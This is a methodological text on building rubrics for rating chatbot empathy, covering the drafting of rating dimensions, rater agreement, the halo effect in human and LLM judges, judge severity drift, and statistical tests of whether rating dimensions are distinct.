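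Some evidence suggests that visible behaviours also indicate broader qualities such as empathy. In a follow-up to the experiment with 968 people, independent raters chose the more empathic of two conversations, and their choices corresponded to the measured changes in behaviour. But a phrase can be validating in one context and patronising in another, according to the same paper. Visible behaviour is therefore best used as evidence for a judgement, and the rating question should still name the quality being judged.

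### Three drafts of one dimension

In the exam example, a user has failed a licensing exam again and has not told their spouse. The dimension "understands the specifics" is the hardest of the three to define. A first draft might be:

> **Draft 1.** How well does the chatbot understand the user's situation? (1 = not at all, 5 = very well)

This asks about something in the chatbot that no rater can see, and it gives no description of the levels. One rater might give Reply A a 4 because it sounds caring, and another might give it a 1 because it never mentions the exam. A second draft replaces understanding with something countable:

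> **Draft 2.** How many details of the user's situation does the reply mention?
> 0 = none. "I'm so sorry you're hurting."
> 1 = one. "Failing an exam is hard."
> 2 = two or more. "You failed your exam again, and you haven't told your spouse."

Raters should now agree almost every time, and affection no longer earns points. But a chatbot can get the top score by repeating the message. It can also get the top score while misreading it, as Reply B would if the user had kept quiet because the spouse was in surgery. A third draft brings back the judgement and limits what the rater has to decide:

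> **Draft 3.** Does the reply say what the details of the user's situation may mean for them? Copy the words in the reply that show this and the words in the user's message that support them.
> 0 = mentions no details, or makes a claim that the message contradicts. "I'm so sorry you're hurting."
> 1 = repeats or paraphrases details without saying what they may mean. "You failed your exam again, and you haven't told your spouse."
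> 2 = connects details to a feeling or consequence that the message gives some reason to expect. "You've failed again, and since you haven't told your spouse, you may be dealing with it alone."
> Give no credit for length, affection or questions.

| Reply | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | Depends on the rater | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the user's message | Depends on the rater | 2 | 1 |
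| Reply B | Depends on the rater | 2 | 2 |
| Reply B, if the spouse is in surgery | Depends on the rater | 2 | 0 |

Raters are asked to copy out words because Chen and colleagues found that their LLM scored more consistently when it had to cite specific cues. Raters will probably agree less on Draft 3 than on Draft 2, because they may differ over what the message gives reason to expect. But the extra agreement on Draft 2 comes from ignoring the misreading that the dimension is supposed to catch. An AI could also understand the user perfectly but say little about it in its reply. That reply would score low, so "expresses an understanding of the specifics" would be a better name for the dimension.

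### Running a pilot

A pilot should include replies that probably deserve each score. Kumar and colleagues did this for three of their datasets by taking 10 conversations from the quarter that crowdworkers had rated highest, 10 from the lowest quarter and 30 from the middle. Even careful raters may get a low kappa without such a spread. Ordinary replies tend to be more alike, so kappa may be lower for them than in the pilot.

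At least three raters should score the replies independently, because the kappas for each pair can show where a problem is. On EPITOME's interpretations question, two of Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but only at 0.26 and 0.29 with the third. The third expert apparently read the question differently, which the median of 0.29 doesn't show. If LLMs will do the final scoring, the pilot should include more than one. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had LLMs write and apply their own rubrics. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but different models agreed less, so a clear result from one LLM may depend on how that model reads the words.

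The raters should then discuss their disagreements, and the evaluator should revise the question. Chen and colleagues found that simplifying their definitions reduced inconsistency more than elaborating on them did. Raters need new replies for the second round, because they already know what the others think about the old ones.

Small pilots give uncertain estimates of agreement. In *What Users Cannot See*, the two clinically trained raters had a kappa of 0.40 for endorsement on 60 replies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, or from almost no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement. If a larger pilot still shows only moderate agreement on an important dimension, the evaluator can average several raters' scores instead of dropping it. In the therapy study, averaging raised the reliability of interpretation from about 0.52 for one student to 0.76 for three.

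## Keeping an overall impression from colouring every rating

Raters can agree on what a question means and still answer it from their overall impression of the reply. This halo effect harms a split rubric more than a single score, because the sub-scores may all reflect that same impression.

### Thorndike's suspicion

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after revisiting a 1915 study in which raters judged men on intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other traits. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, quote his remark that the ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness is suspicious because we would expect some traits to be more closely linked than others. Technical skill, for example, presumably has more to do with intelligence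 than with reliability. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that impression affect every rating.

In 1990, Fisicaro and Lance distinguished three ways this could happen, which Kim describes in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* (2020). A rater might like Reply A in general and score it higher on everything. The rater might notice its warmth and let that affect the other scores. Or the rater might not see the difference between acknowledging a feeling and understanding a situation. Clearer anchors should help with the last problem, but they may do little about the other two.

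Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, defined halo as "putatively inflated correlations". The inflation is putative because a correlation between ratings is inflated only if it exceeds the correlation between the qualities themselves, which nobody can observe. Cooper also described a "halo-accuracy paradox", in which ratings with more halo are not reliably less accurate. According to Kim, a 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer found only a weak relation between halo and accuracy. One possible reason is that when good qualities go together, an overall impression contains some information about each of them. Halo may therefore matter little to an evaluator who only wants to rank chatbots by total score, but it could make the sub-scores mostly useless for finding out what each chatbot does badly.

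### Why a high correlation is not proof

Suppose that each score is the sum of a true quality, with a variance of 1, and the rater's impression, with a variance of h². To keep things simple, suppose also that impressions are unrelated to the true qualities and that there is no other error. The correlation between two scores is then

r = (ρ + s·h²) / (1 + h²),

where ρ is the correlation between the two true qualities and s is the correlation between the impressions behind the two scores. If one rater gives both scores on the strength of one impression, s is 1. With ρ = 0.3 and h² = 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.53. But they would also correlate at 0.53 if the qualities themselves did and there were no halo at all.

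The formula also applies when different raters score the two dimensions. If their impressions are unrelated, s is 0 and the correlation falls to 0.20, below the true 0.3, because the impressions now act as random error. If both raters are swayed by the same endearments, s is close to 1 and the correlation barely changes. Using separate raters can therefore reduce halo, but it may not recover the true correlation.

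Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the same objection to correlational studies in *The Halo Effect*, because people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. To show that an impression changes ratings, a researcher has to change the impression while keeping what is being rated the same.

They did this with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a noticeable accent. He recorded two interviews, answering the same questions warmly in one and coldly in the other. Half of the 118 students saw each version. Most of the warm group found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so 34 other students watched the recordings without sound. They rated his appearance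 and mannerisms almost the same in both. This check could not cover his accent, which may have been harsher in the cold interview.

Most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This is a problem for rubrics that tell raters to score each dimension independently, because raters may sincerely believe they are doing so when they are not.

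Correlations between ratings can also miss real differences in how closely qualities are related. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between qualities varied widely. The correlations between their ratings changed fairly little, and only extreme differences in the true correlation changed them reliably. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because nobody had found a way to separate real links between qualities from illusory ones.

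### The layout and order of a rubric

Halo can come from the rubric as well as the raters. Humphry and Heldsinger studied a writing test in Western Australia that about 87,000 pupils took each year. Around 200 trained raters scored the stories on nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7, using a grid where the levels lined up. Pupils' total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Their reading and mathematics scores showed no such bunching.

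The researchers first suspected that raters were repeating their overall judgement, so they had 27 raters score 632 pieces of writing, with each rater scoring only one criterion without knowing the other scores. To their surprise, the apparent halo remained. They next found that the score descriptions for different criteria overlapped. A story with "a beginning and a complication", which earned a 2 for form, would almost inevitably have "two or more connected ideas", which earned a 2 for organisation. Removing the overlap reduced the halo only modestly.

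Finally, a team compared about 100 pieces of writing and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could tell apart. Vocabulary got seven levels and paragraphing got three. The bunching had appeared in each of the previous five years, but it was absent for the next three. Humphry and Heldsinger conclude that the main cause had been giving the criteria equal numbers of levels. Raters either had to invent distinctions to fill a criterion's levels or had too few levels for the distinctions they could see.

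Some halo effect could have remained after the change without causing bunching. A rater who considered a story middling in every respect would now give it 3 out of 6 for vocabulary and 1 out of 2 for paragraphing, so the total would no longer be a multiple of nine. The new rubric also changed several criteria and descriptions. Still, raters' scoring patterns and comments suggested that they were making finer distinctions. The exam rubric has three levels for every dimension, which is convenient but may not match the differences that raters can see.

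The order of the criteria may matter as well. As early as 1949, Stockford and Bissell reported that correlations between traits varied with how far apart the traits were on the form. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, mention this finding in a review of about 20 articles on rating errors. They found that researchers were measuring halo in four different ways:

- how strongly the dimensions correlate
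- how few factors account for the scores
- how little one person's scores vary across dimensions
- whether a rater scores particular people higher or lower across the board than other raters do

These measures can disagree, as they did in Kim's study. Eleven newly trained raters in South Korea scored 30 essays by learners of English on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They went through the criteria in that order, in reverse order and in random order, in sessions at least a week apart. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score.

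| Measure | Standard order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria (lower means less halo) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Separation of the criteria's average difficulty (higher means less halo) | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |
| Variance of an essay's scores across criteria (higher means less halo) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Raters whose scores were suspiciously uniform | 4 | 2 | 3 |

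Kim concludes that random order reduced halo slightly for the group. The first two measures support this, but the third favours the standard order and the fourth the reverse order. Kim argues that the fixed orders produced more halo because they always put similar criteria next to each other, so that a score for content influenced the score for organisation. If that is right, an evaluator who can't randomise the order could at least keep similar dimensions apart.

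Kim also had four experienced teachers score the essays on one criterion per session, again with at least a week between sessions. Their scores for different criteria correlated at only 0.39 on average, which shows that people can score these essays differently on different criteria. Experience could explain much of the difference between the teachers and the novices, so the result doesn't show that separate sessions reduce halo.

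### Measuring halo in LLM judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this tradition to language models. Twelve LLM judges from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. They gave every essay 0 to 200 points on each of five competencies. Most of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

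The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and were 0.64 for the human scores published with the essays. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so these figures say little about halo. Sunkavalli therefore calculated *residual halo*, which is the correlation that remains after a statistical model has allowed for the overall quality of each essay. The model is a many-facet Rasch model:

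log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ω − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives level k, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ω the effect of the repetition (first, second or third scoring), and τₖ the difficulty of reaching level k rather than the level below. The model gives an expected score for each judge, essay and competency. The standardised residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread. For each judge, Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for every pair of competencies and averaged the ten correlations.

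With the exam rubric, the model might predict scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 on the three dimensions for each of two replies. If the judge gives the first reply 2 on every dimension, all three residuals are positive. If the judge gives the second reply 0 on every dimension, all three are negative. Across many replies, this pattern would produce high residual halo. A judge that was too generous on one dimension and too strict on another would have low or negative residual halo.

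The measure has two weaknesses. It misses any impression that all the judges share. If they all like endearments, for example, the model will treat endearments as part of the reply's quality, so their shared preference won't appear in the residuals. The measure also can't distinguish a judge showing a halo effect from one that has good reasons to rate a reply higher than the other judges do.

The average residual halo of the 12 judges was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same figure for trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays on separate traits. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for the other, or 0.148 overall. The difference between the judges and the humans was 0.116, just above the plan's threshold of 0.10 for counting the judges as having more halo. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different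 languages, with different rubrics.

So Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and put everyone into one model for each set. This reversed the result:

| Essay set | 11 LLM judges (median) | Two human raters, same model | Human raters, modelled alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

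No judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. But the human figures were much higher in the last column than in the one before it, although the raters and the method of calculation were the same. This is probably because 11 judges outnumber two people, so the joint model's estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the judges' ratings. A person who disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole would have residuals in the same direction on every trait, and the measure would count that disagreement as halo. The second comparison may therefore overstate the human raters' halo.

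Sunkavalli considers the question open and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the results of the first. The reversal supports the 1993 warning about measures of halo. An evaluator can compare residual halo between two ways of using the same judge on the same replies, but comparing figures across studies is of little use.

### One call for each dimension

An LLM that gives five scores in one response writes each score with the earlier ones in its context, so a high first score could raise the rest. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues reported this kind of anchoring in LLM judges that rated several attributes together. Rating each attribute in a separate call prevents it, because the judge's other scores are never in its context.

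Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Portuguese essays, using the six cheapest judges and a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo in LLM judges, but it comes from an unplanned, exploratory test on essays rather than character. The judges were also weaker than the best models available by late 2026. Warmth and understanding might be harder for a judge to separate than grammar and argument, since the same sentence in a reply is often evidence for both.

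The correlation between residuals could also have fallen without the scores becoming more accurate. Judges in the main study scored with some randomness, and the random errors in separate calls are unrelated, so they would lower the correlation even if the judge's overall impression were as strong as before.

The Australian experiment seems to contradict this result, since giving each rater a single criterion did not remove the apparent halo. The two studies measured halo differently, but both results make sense if halo has more than one source. Separate calls or raters stop one score from influencing the next, but they don't remove any overlap between the definitions or any impression the text gives every reader. The Berlin wisdom project, for example, used separate raters for each criterion and still found substantial correlations.

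Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two arrangements on newer models and a wider range of texts, including chatbot replies, dialogues and learners' essays. Three LLM judges scored 5,003 combinations of text and criterion, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric shown. The study mainly compared the LLM judges with two *decision models*, which read a whole rubric and return only a probability for each permitted answer. The decision models were often as accurate as the LLM judges under either arrangement, so separate requests evidently did not give LLM judges a decisive advantage in accuracy. Separate requests could still affect halo, because a judge could get as many scores right while making less uniform mistakes.

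The study also found errors that separate requests don't remove. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Even with one criterion per request, the average weighted kappa on one set of learners' essays was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. If a different LLM rates each dimension, the ratings may therefore be less independent than they appear.

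### Judges differ in severity, and change

Halo is a problem within one reply's scores. An evaluator who repeats ratings over months, or combines ratings from several judges, also has to consider *severity*, a judge's tendency to give low or high scores in general. Sunkavalli's judges differed enormously in severity even though their scores correlated with the human scores almost equally well. These are seven of the twelve, with severity in points on the 1,000-point scale:

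| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart. On the English essays, the gap between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Rewording the English rubric also considerably changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe. If one judge scores empathy and another scores honesty, a chatbot could appear more empathic than honest only because the first judge is more lenient.

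A new version of a model can behave like a different rater. All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, so a developer who switched mid-project would have seen scores fall sharply for writing that had not changed. Halo can shift too, and not always in the same direction as severity. Nova 2 Lite was much closer to the human average in severity than its predecessor, but had almost twice the residual halo.

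### A procedure for collecting ratings

Suppose an evaluator has 500 replies, 100 from each of five chatbots, and wants to score them on the three dimensions of the exam rubric.

**Each call or rater can score just one dimension.** With three dimensions, an LLM judge then needs 1,500 calls instead of 500. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each, so the extra calls might add only a few dollars, although long conversations and stronger judges would cost more. Using human raters means paying three groups to read everything. A cheaper method is to have the same person score all the replies on one dimension before starting the next. *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926) recommended this for rating workers. Waiting a week between dimensions, as in Kim's study, makes the earlier scores harder to remember.

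This step cannot fix overlapping definitions or an impression that every rater gets from the same text. It could also cause a rater who is asked only about understanding to reward warmth in that rating, because there is nowhere else to record it. The instruction in Draft 3 to give no credit for affection should help.

**Raters should see the replies and dimensions in shuffled order.** If they see 100 replies from one chatbot in a row, an early opinion of it may carry over. If the same people score several dimensions, the order of the dimensions should vary from rater to rater. Three dimensions have six possible orders, so six raters can each use a different one. The order makes no difference for an LLM that scores each dimension in a separate, independent call. Shuffling takes little work beyond some record-keeping, but it only spreads the effects of order evenly across the replies and doesn't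 remove them from each rater's scores.

The score levels within a dimension should stay in a fixed order. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores when the levels were listed from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5.

**Hiding which model wrote each reply can help keep the source from influencing the ratings.** Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students rated an essay much higher when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. LLM judges that know the source could rely on it just as easily. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a rule that predicted human ratings of answers to questions using only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge that read the answers did significantly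 better.

The evaluator has to remove names, self-descriptions and perhaps distinctive formatting, which takes time and may delete something users would have reacted to. Raters may still recognise a chatbot from its style. An LLM judge may favour text from its own model, so it should not be one of the five chatbots under test.

**The evaluator rescores a fixed set of replies on every dimension at regular intervals**, and whenever the judge or the prompt changes. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays scored by both versions of a judge were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change needed about 100 essays. For this project, 20 fixed replies would add 60 calls per check. If people have scored the examples too, the evaluator can correct a judge's average severity. With 100 such essays, Sunkavalli reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points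 to 160. Most of the error remained because judges and people also disagreed about individual essays.

The fixed examples should stay out of the judge's prompt. When Li and colleagues added a model answer with a score of 5, GPT-4o changed about 45% of its scores. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but an evaluator who adds an example halfway through can no longer compare the earlier scores with the later ones.

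Twenty examples can reveal that a judge has become stricter, but they are too few to show that its halo has grown. With 20 replies, a correlation of 0.3 between two dimensions has a standard error of about 0.2, so only a large change could be distinguished from chance. A growing halo is easier to notice if the examples include some replies like A, which are warm but miss the details, and some that are accurate but cold, because the judge will start to score each of these replies more evenly across dimensions.

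## Testing whether the dimensions are separate

Separate calls and shuffled replies make halo less likely, but they don't show whether the scores measure different qualities. If ratings of "acknowledges feelings" and "understands the specifics" correlate at 0.63, the two dimensions might overlap but still be distinct, or raters might be scoring one quality twice with a lot of random error. Several statistical tests can help an evaluator decide, but they make different assumptions, and the same pair can pass one and fail another.

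### Correcting for random error

To estimate what the correlation would be without random error, an evaluator can use the reliabilities of the two scores:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

With invented reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.70, correcting the correlation of 0.63 for unreliability gives 0.63 / √(0.75 × 0.70) = 0.87. Squaring the correlation gives an estimate of how much variation the dimensions share, which rises from 40% to 76% after the correction.

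The correction for unreliability can be large for LLM judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities as low as 0.34 for ratings of whether a line of dialogue is understandable, and between 0.66 and 0.89 for ratings of helpfulness and complexity. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.89 would correlate at no more than about 0.55 even if they measured the same thing. An evaluator who saw a correlation of 0.5 could easily mistake them for separate dimensions.

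The result also depends on how the evaluator estimated reliability. Rerunning the same judge might give reliabilities of 0.95, because the judge repeats its own habits, and the corrected correlation would be 0.66. Estimating reliability from the agreement between different raters counts those habits as error. But the formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and halo pushes both of a rater's scores in the same direction. The corrected correlation is then too high, and can even exceed 1. Taking the two scores from different raters avoids most of this problem, unless the raters share an impression.

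### Comparing questions within and between dimensions

If a rubric has several questions for each dimension, the evaluator can estimate the corrected correlation from the questions themselves. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt, in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed the *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT) for this purpose:

HTMT = (average correlation between questions from different dimensions) / √(average correlation within x × average correlation within y).

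In an invented example, three questions about feelings correlate with one another at 0.60 on average, and three questions about specifics correlate with one another at 0.54. The average correlation between the two sets is 0.51. HTMT is then 0.51 / √(0.60 × 0.54) = 0.90.

*Impact of social media usage on academic performance of university students* used the ratio to check its own questionnaires. It reports that Henseler and colleagues consider values above 0.90 a serious problem and recommend staying below 0.85 when the dimensions differ more in meaning. *The initial development and validation of the Social Adaptability Skills Questionnaire* calls the exact thresholds debatable and instead tests whether the ratio is below 1, by recalculating it in many random resamples of the data. If most of the resampled ratios for the invented example fell between 0.84 and 0.96, the dimensions would pass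 that test, fail the 0.85 cutoff and be borderline on the 0.90 one. A ratio below 1 shows only that the dimensions aren't identical, which is a weak reason to ask raters to score both.

HTMT assumes that every question reflects its dimension equally well. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, consider this unlikely in most studies and offer a version that doesn't require it. HTMT's logic also applies only to reflective constructs, as the documentation of the statistics program SmartPLS notes in *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*, so the ratio means little for a formative dimension. The exam rubric has only one question per dimension, so an evaluator can't calculate HTMT for it as it stands.

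### Predicting one score from all the others

Two dimensions may look separate in every pairwise comparison even though the other scores together predict one of them. The variance inflation factor (VIF), which Kumar and colleagues calculated for their rating questions, detects this:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of one score's variation that the others predict. With an invented R² of 0.90, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10, the level that most of the Perceived Empathy questions exceeded.

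For example, suppose feelings and specifics are unrelated and equally variable, and raters score "overall support" by adding them. Overall support correlates at only 0.71 with each, but the two together predict it perfectly, so its VIF is infinite. A low VIF is less informative because random error lowers it, so careless rating can make redundant dimensions look separate. If two scores measure the same quality with a reliability of 0.5 each, they correlate at 0.5 and have a VIF of 1.33.

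### Comparing experts with an LLM judge

None of these calculations can tell a real link between two qualities from a halo in the ratings. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. This invented example has two dimensions as the traits, and experts and an LLM judge as the methods:

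| | Experts: feelings | Experts: specifics | Judge: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: specifics | 0.48 | | |
| Judge: feelings | 0.60 | 0.42 | |
| Judge: specifics | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. Scores for the same dimension from different methods should correlate well, which is evidence of convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different dimensions, whether those come from different methods or the same one.

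The experts' and the judge's scores correlate at 0.60 on feelings and 0.55 on specifics, but at 0.42 when one scores feelings and the other scores specifics, so they agree on something particular to each dimension. The experts pass the test because their own scores for the two dimensions correlate at 0.48, which is lower than both same-dimension correlations. The judge fails because its scores for the two dimensions correlate at 0.82, which is higher than both. Its scores for understanding the specifics are more closely related to its own scores for feelings than to the experts' scores for specifics.

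The experts and the judge rated the same replies, so a real link between the two qualities can't easily explain why the judge's correlation is so much higher. Random error could explain part of the difference. Suppose the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.65 and the judge's 0.95. After correcting for this error, the two dimensions correlate at 0.74 for the experts and 0.86 for the judge. Agreement between the experts and the judge becomes 0.76 for feelings and 0.70 for specifics. The judge still fails, but the experts now pass on feelings and narrowly fail on specifics. Evaluators should also include reliabilities in the table, as Campbell and Fiske did.

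A second LLM is a poor replacement for the experts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine LLM judges on items with known answers. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If two LLM judges have the same halo, it will also raise the correlation between one judge's feelings score and the other's specifics score, and that correlation will look like a real link in the table.

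### Looking for factors

With more than a few questions, evaluators usually turn to factor analysis. *Exploratory factor analysis* searches for a small number of factors that could have produced the correlations, without being told which questions belong together. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used it on 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, which had compared chatbots' answers on five criteria. They found three factors and named them quality, accuracy and brevity. The first three columns of numbers show each criterion's loadings on the factors:

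| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

Scores for correctness, completeness and style rise and fall together, conciseness is largely separate, and safety has almost nothing in common with the rest. But the researchers chose the factors' names, and the one they called quality could equally be a halo effect, since a judge's overall impression of an answer would also make its scores rise together. Safety might look separate only because few of the questions raised a safety issue, leaving the judge little to score. The number of factors is also uncertain. The researchers used a lower cutoff than usual for keeping factors, and a three-factor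 model has 12 adjustable loadings to reproduce only 10 correlations, so it was almost certain to fit.

In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the evaluator states in advance which questions belong to which dimension and tests whether the data fit that grouping. Suppose two dimensions have two questions each. As in the invented HTMT example, the correlations within the dimensions are 0.60 and 0.54, and all four correlations between questions from different dimensions are 0.51. If one factor produced all the scores, each correlation would be the product of two loadings, so 0.60 × 0.54 and 0.51 × 0.51 would both equal the product of all four loadings. Here they are 0.32 and 0.26. With 40 replies the difference could be chance, but with 5,000 it would be good evidence against a single factor.

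Evaluators more often fit a model with two factors, fit it again with the correlation between the factors set to 1, and check whether the fit gets worse. *HTMT2* traces this test to the statistician Karl Jöreskog in 1971. The test can reject the idea that two sets of questions measure exactly the same thing, but it doesn't show how they differ. The difference might be that the questions in one set all have negative wording, as in the Jefferson empathy scale. In a large sample, the test will also detect differences too small to matter.

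A *bifactor model* divides each question's variation between a general factor, a factor for its own dimension and error. It's useful when the dimensions clearly overlap and the evaluator wants to know how much is left once the overlap is removed. Suppose there are two dimensions with three questions each, and every question loads at 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on its dimension's factor. The error variance of each question is then 1 − 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.35. *Omega-hierarchical* is the share of variation in the total score that comes from the general factor:

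ω_h = (6 × 0.7)² / [(6 × 0.7)² + 2 × (3 × 0.4)² + 6 × 0.35] = 17.64 / 22.62 = 0.78.

In the same calculation for one dimension's three questions, the general factor accounts for 64% of the variation in the sub-score, the dimension itself for 21% and error for 15%. The sub-score would be quite reliable, at 0.85, but only about a quarter of its reliable variation would be specific to that dimension.

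Omega-hierarchical doesn't identify what the general factor is. It could be real empathy, the rater's overall impression or the length of the reply. Bifactor models are also flexible and often fit well even when a different structure produced the data, so a good fit is weak evidence that a general factor exists. None of these models can test whether the dimensions are separate in the current exam rubric, because a single factor can usually reproduce the correlations among three scores exactly. The evaluator would need more questions per dimension.

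### Replies or models

An evaluator who has 100 replies from each of five chatbots can correlate the scores across all 500 replies, within one chatbot's 100 replies, or across the five chatbots' averages. These correlations can be very different.

Suppose each score is the sum of the chatbot's general quality, which is the same for both dimensions, and something specific to the reply and the dimension:

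x = m + e₁ and y = m + e₂.

General quality accounts for 80% of the variation in each score, and the remaining 20% is independent. Over all the chatbots' replies, the correlation is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. Within one chatbot, general quality is the same for every reply, so only the independent parts vary and the correlation is zero. When each chatbot's scores are averaged over 100 replies, the independent part shrinks to 0.20 / 100 = 0.002, and the expected correlation between the averages is 0.80 / 0.802, or above 0.99. The two dimensions therefore look nearly identical in a ranking of chatbots and unrelated in any single chatbot's replies, even though the rater has made no mistakes.

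The ratings in *Style Outweighs Substance* show a similar contrast. Across models, safety's correlation with the overall score averaged 0.73 over four LLM judges. In the factor analysis of single judgements, safety had almost nothing in common with the other criteria. The two analyses aren't perfectly comparable, since the first averages four judges and includes their overall verdicts, while the second uses only GPT-4o's scores on the five criteria. But an evaluator who saw only the first would reach a very different conclusion about whether safety was worth scoring separately than one who saw only the second.

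Whether to analyze scores by chatbot or by reply depends on how people will use them. A buyer choosing between chatbots needs to know whether the dimensions distinguish the chatbots, while a developer deciding which of one chatbot's replies to fix needs to know whether they distinguish replies. To study replies, the evaluator can subtract each chatbot's average from its scores before correlating them. If all the chatbots answered the same messages, subtracting the average for each message also helps, because replies to a message about a bereavement may show more of every kind of empathy than replies to one about a spreadsheet.

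### How many, and how varied

Comparisons between models usually rest on very few data points. The table gives the approximate 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.80:

| Independent data points | Plausible range of the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The evaluator with five chatbots can therefore learn almost nothing about whether two dimensions are separate across chatbots. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) used seven models to test whether six dimensions were distinct. The dimensions based on the models' final answers correlated fairly strongly, while those based on the text of their reasoning were more separate. The paper describes these results as indicative rather than conclusive, partly because the same model families recur across the observations. Two versions of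 one model aren't independent data points, so the ranges in the table are too narrow for many real samples.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had enough models for a rough multitrait-multimethod comparison. It compared models' scores on a new personality questionnaire with their scores on an established one. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, however, so a habit of giving agreeable answers could affect both.

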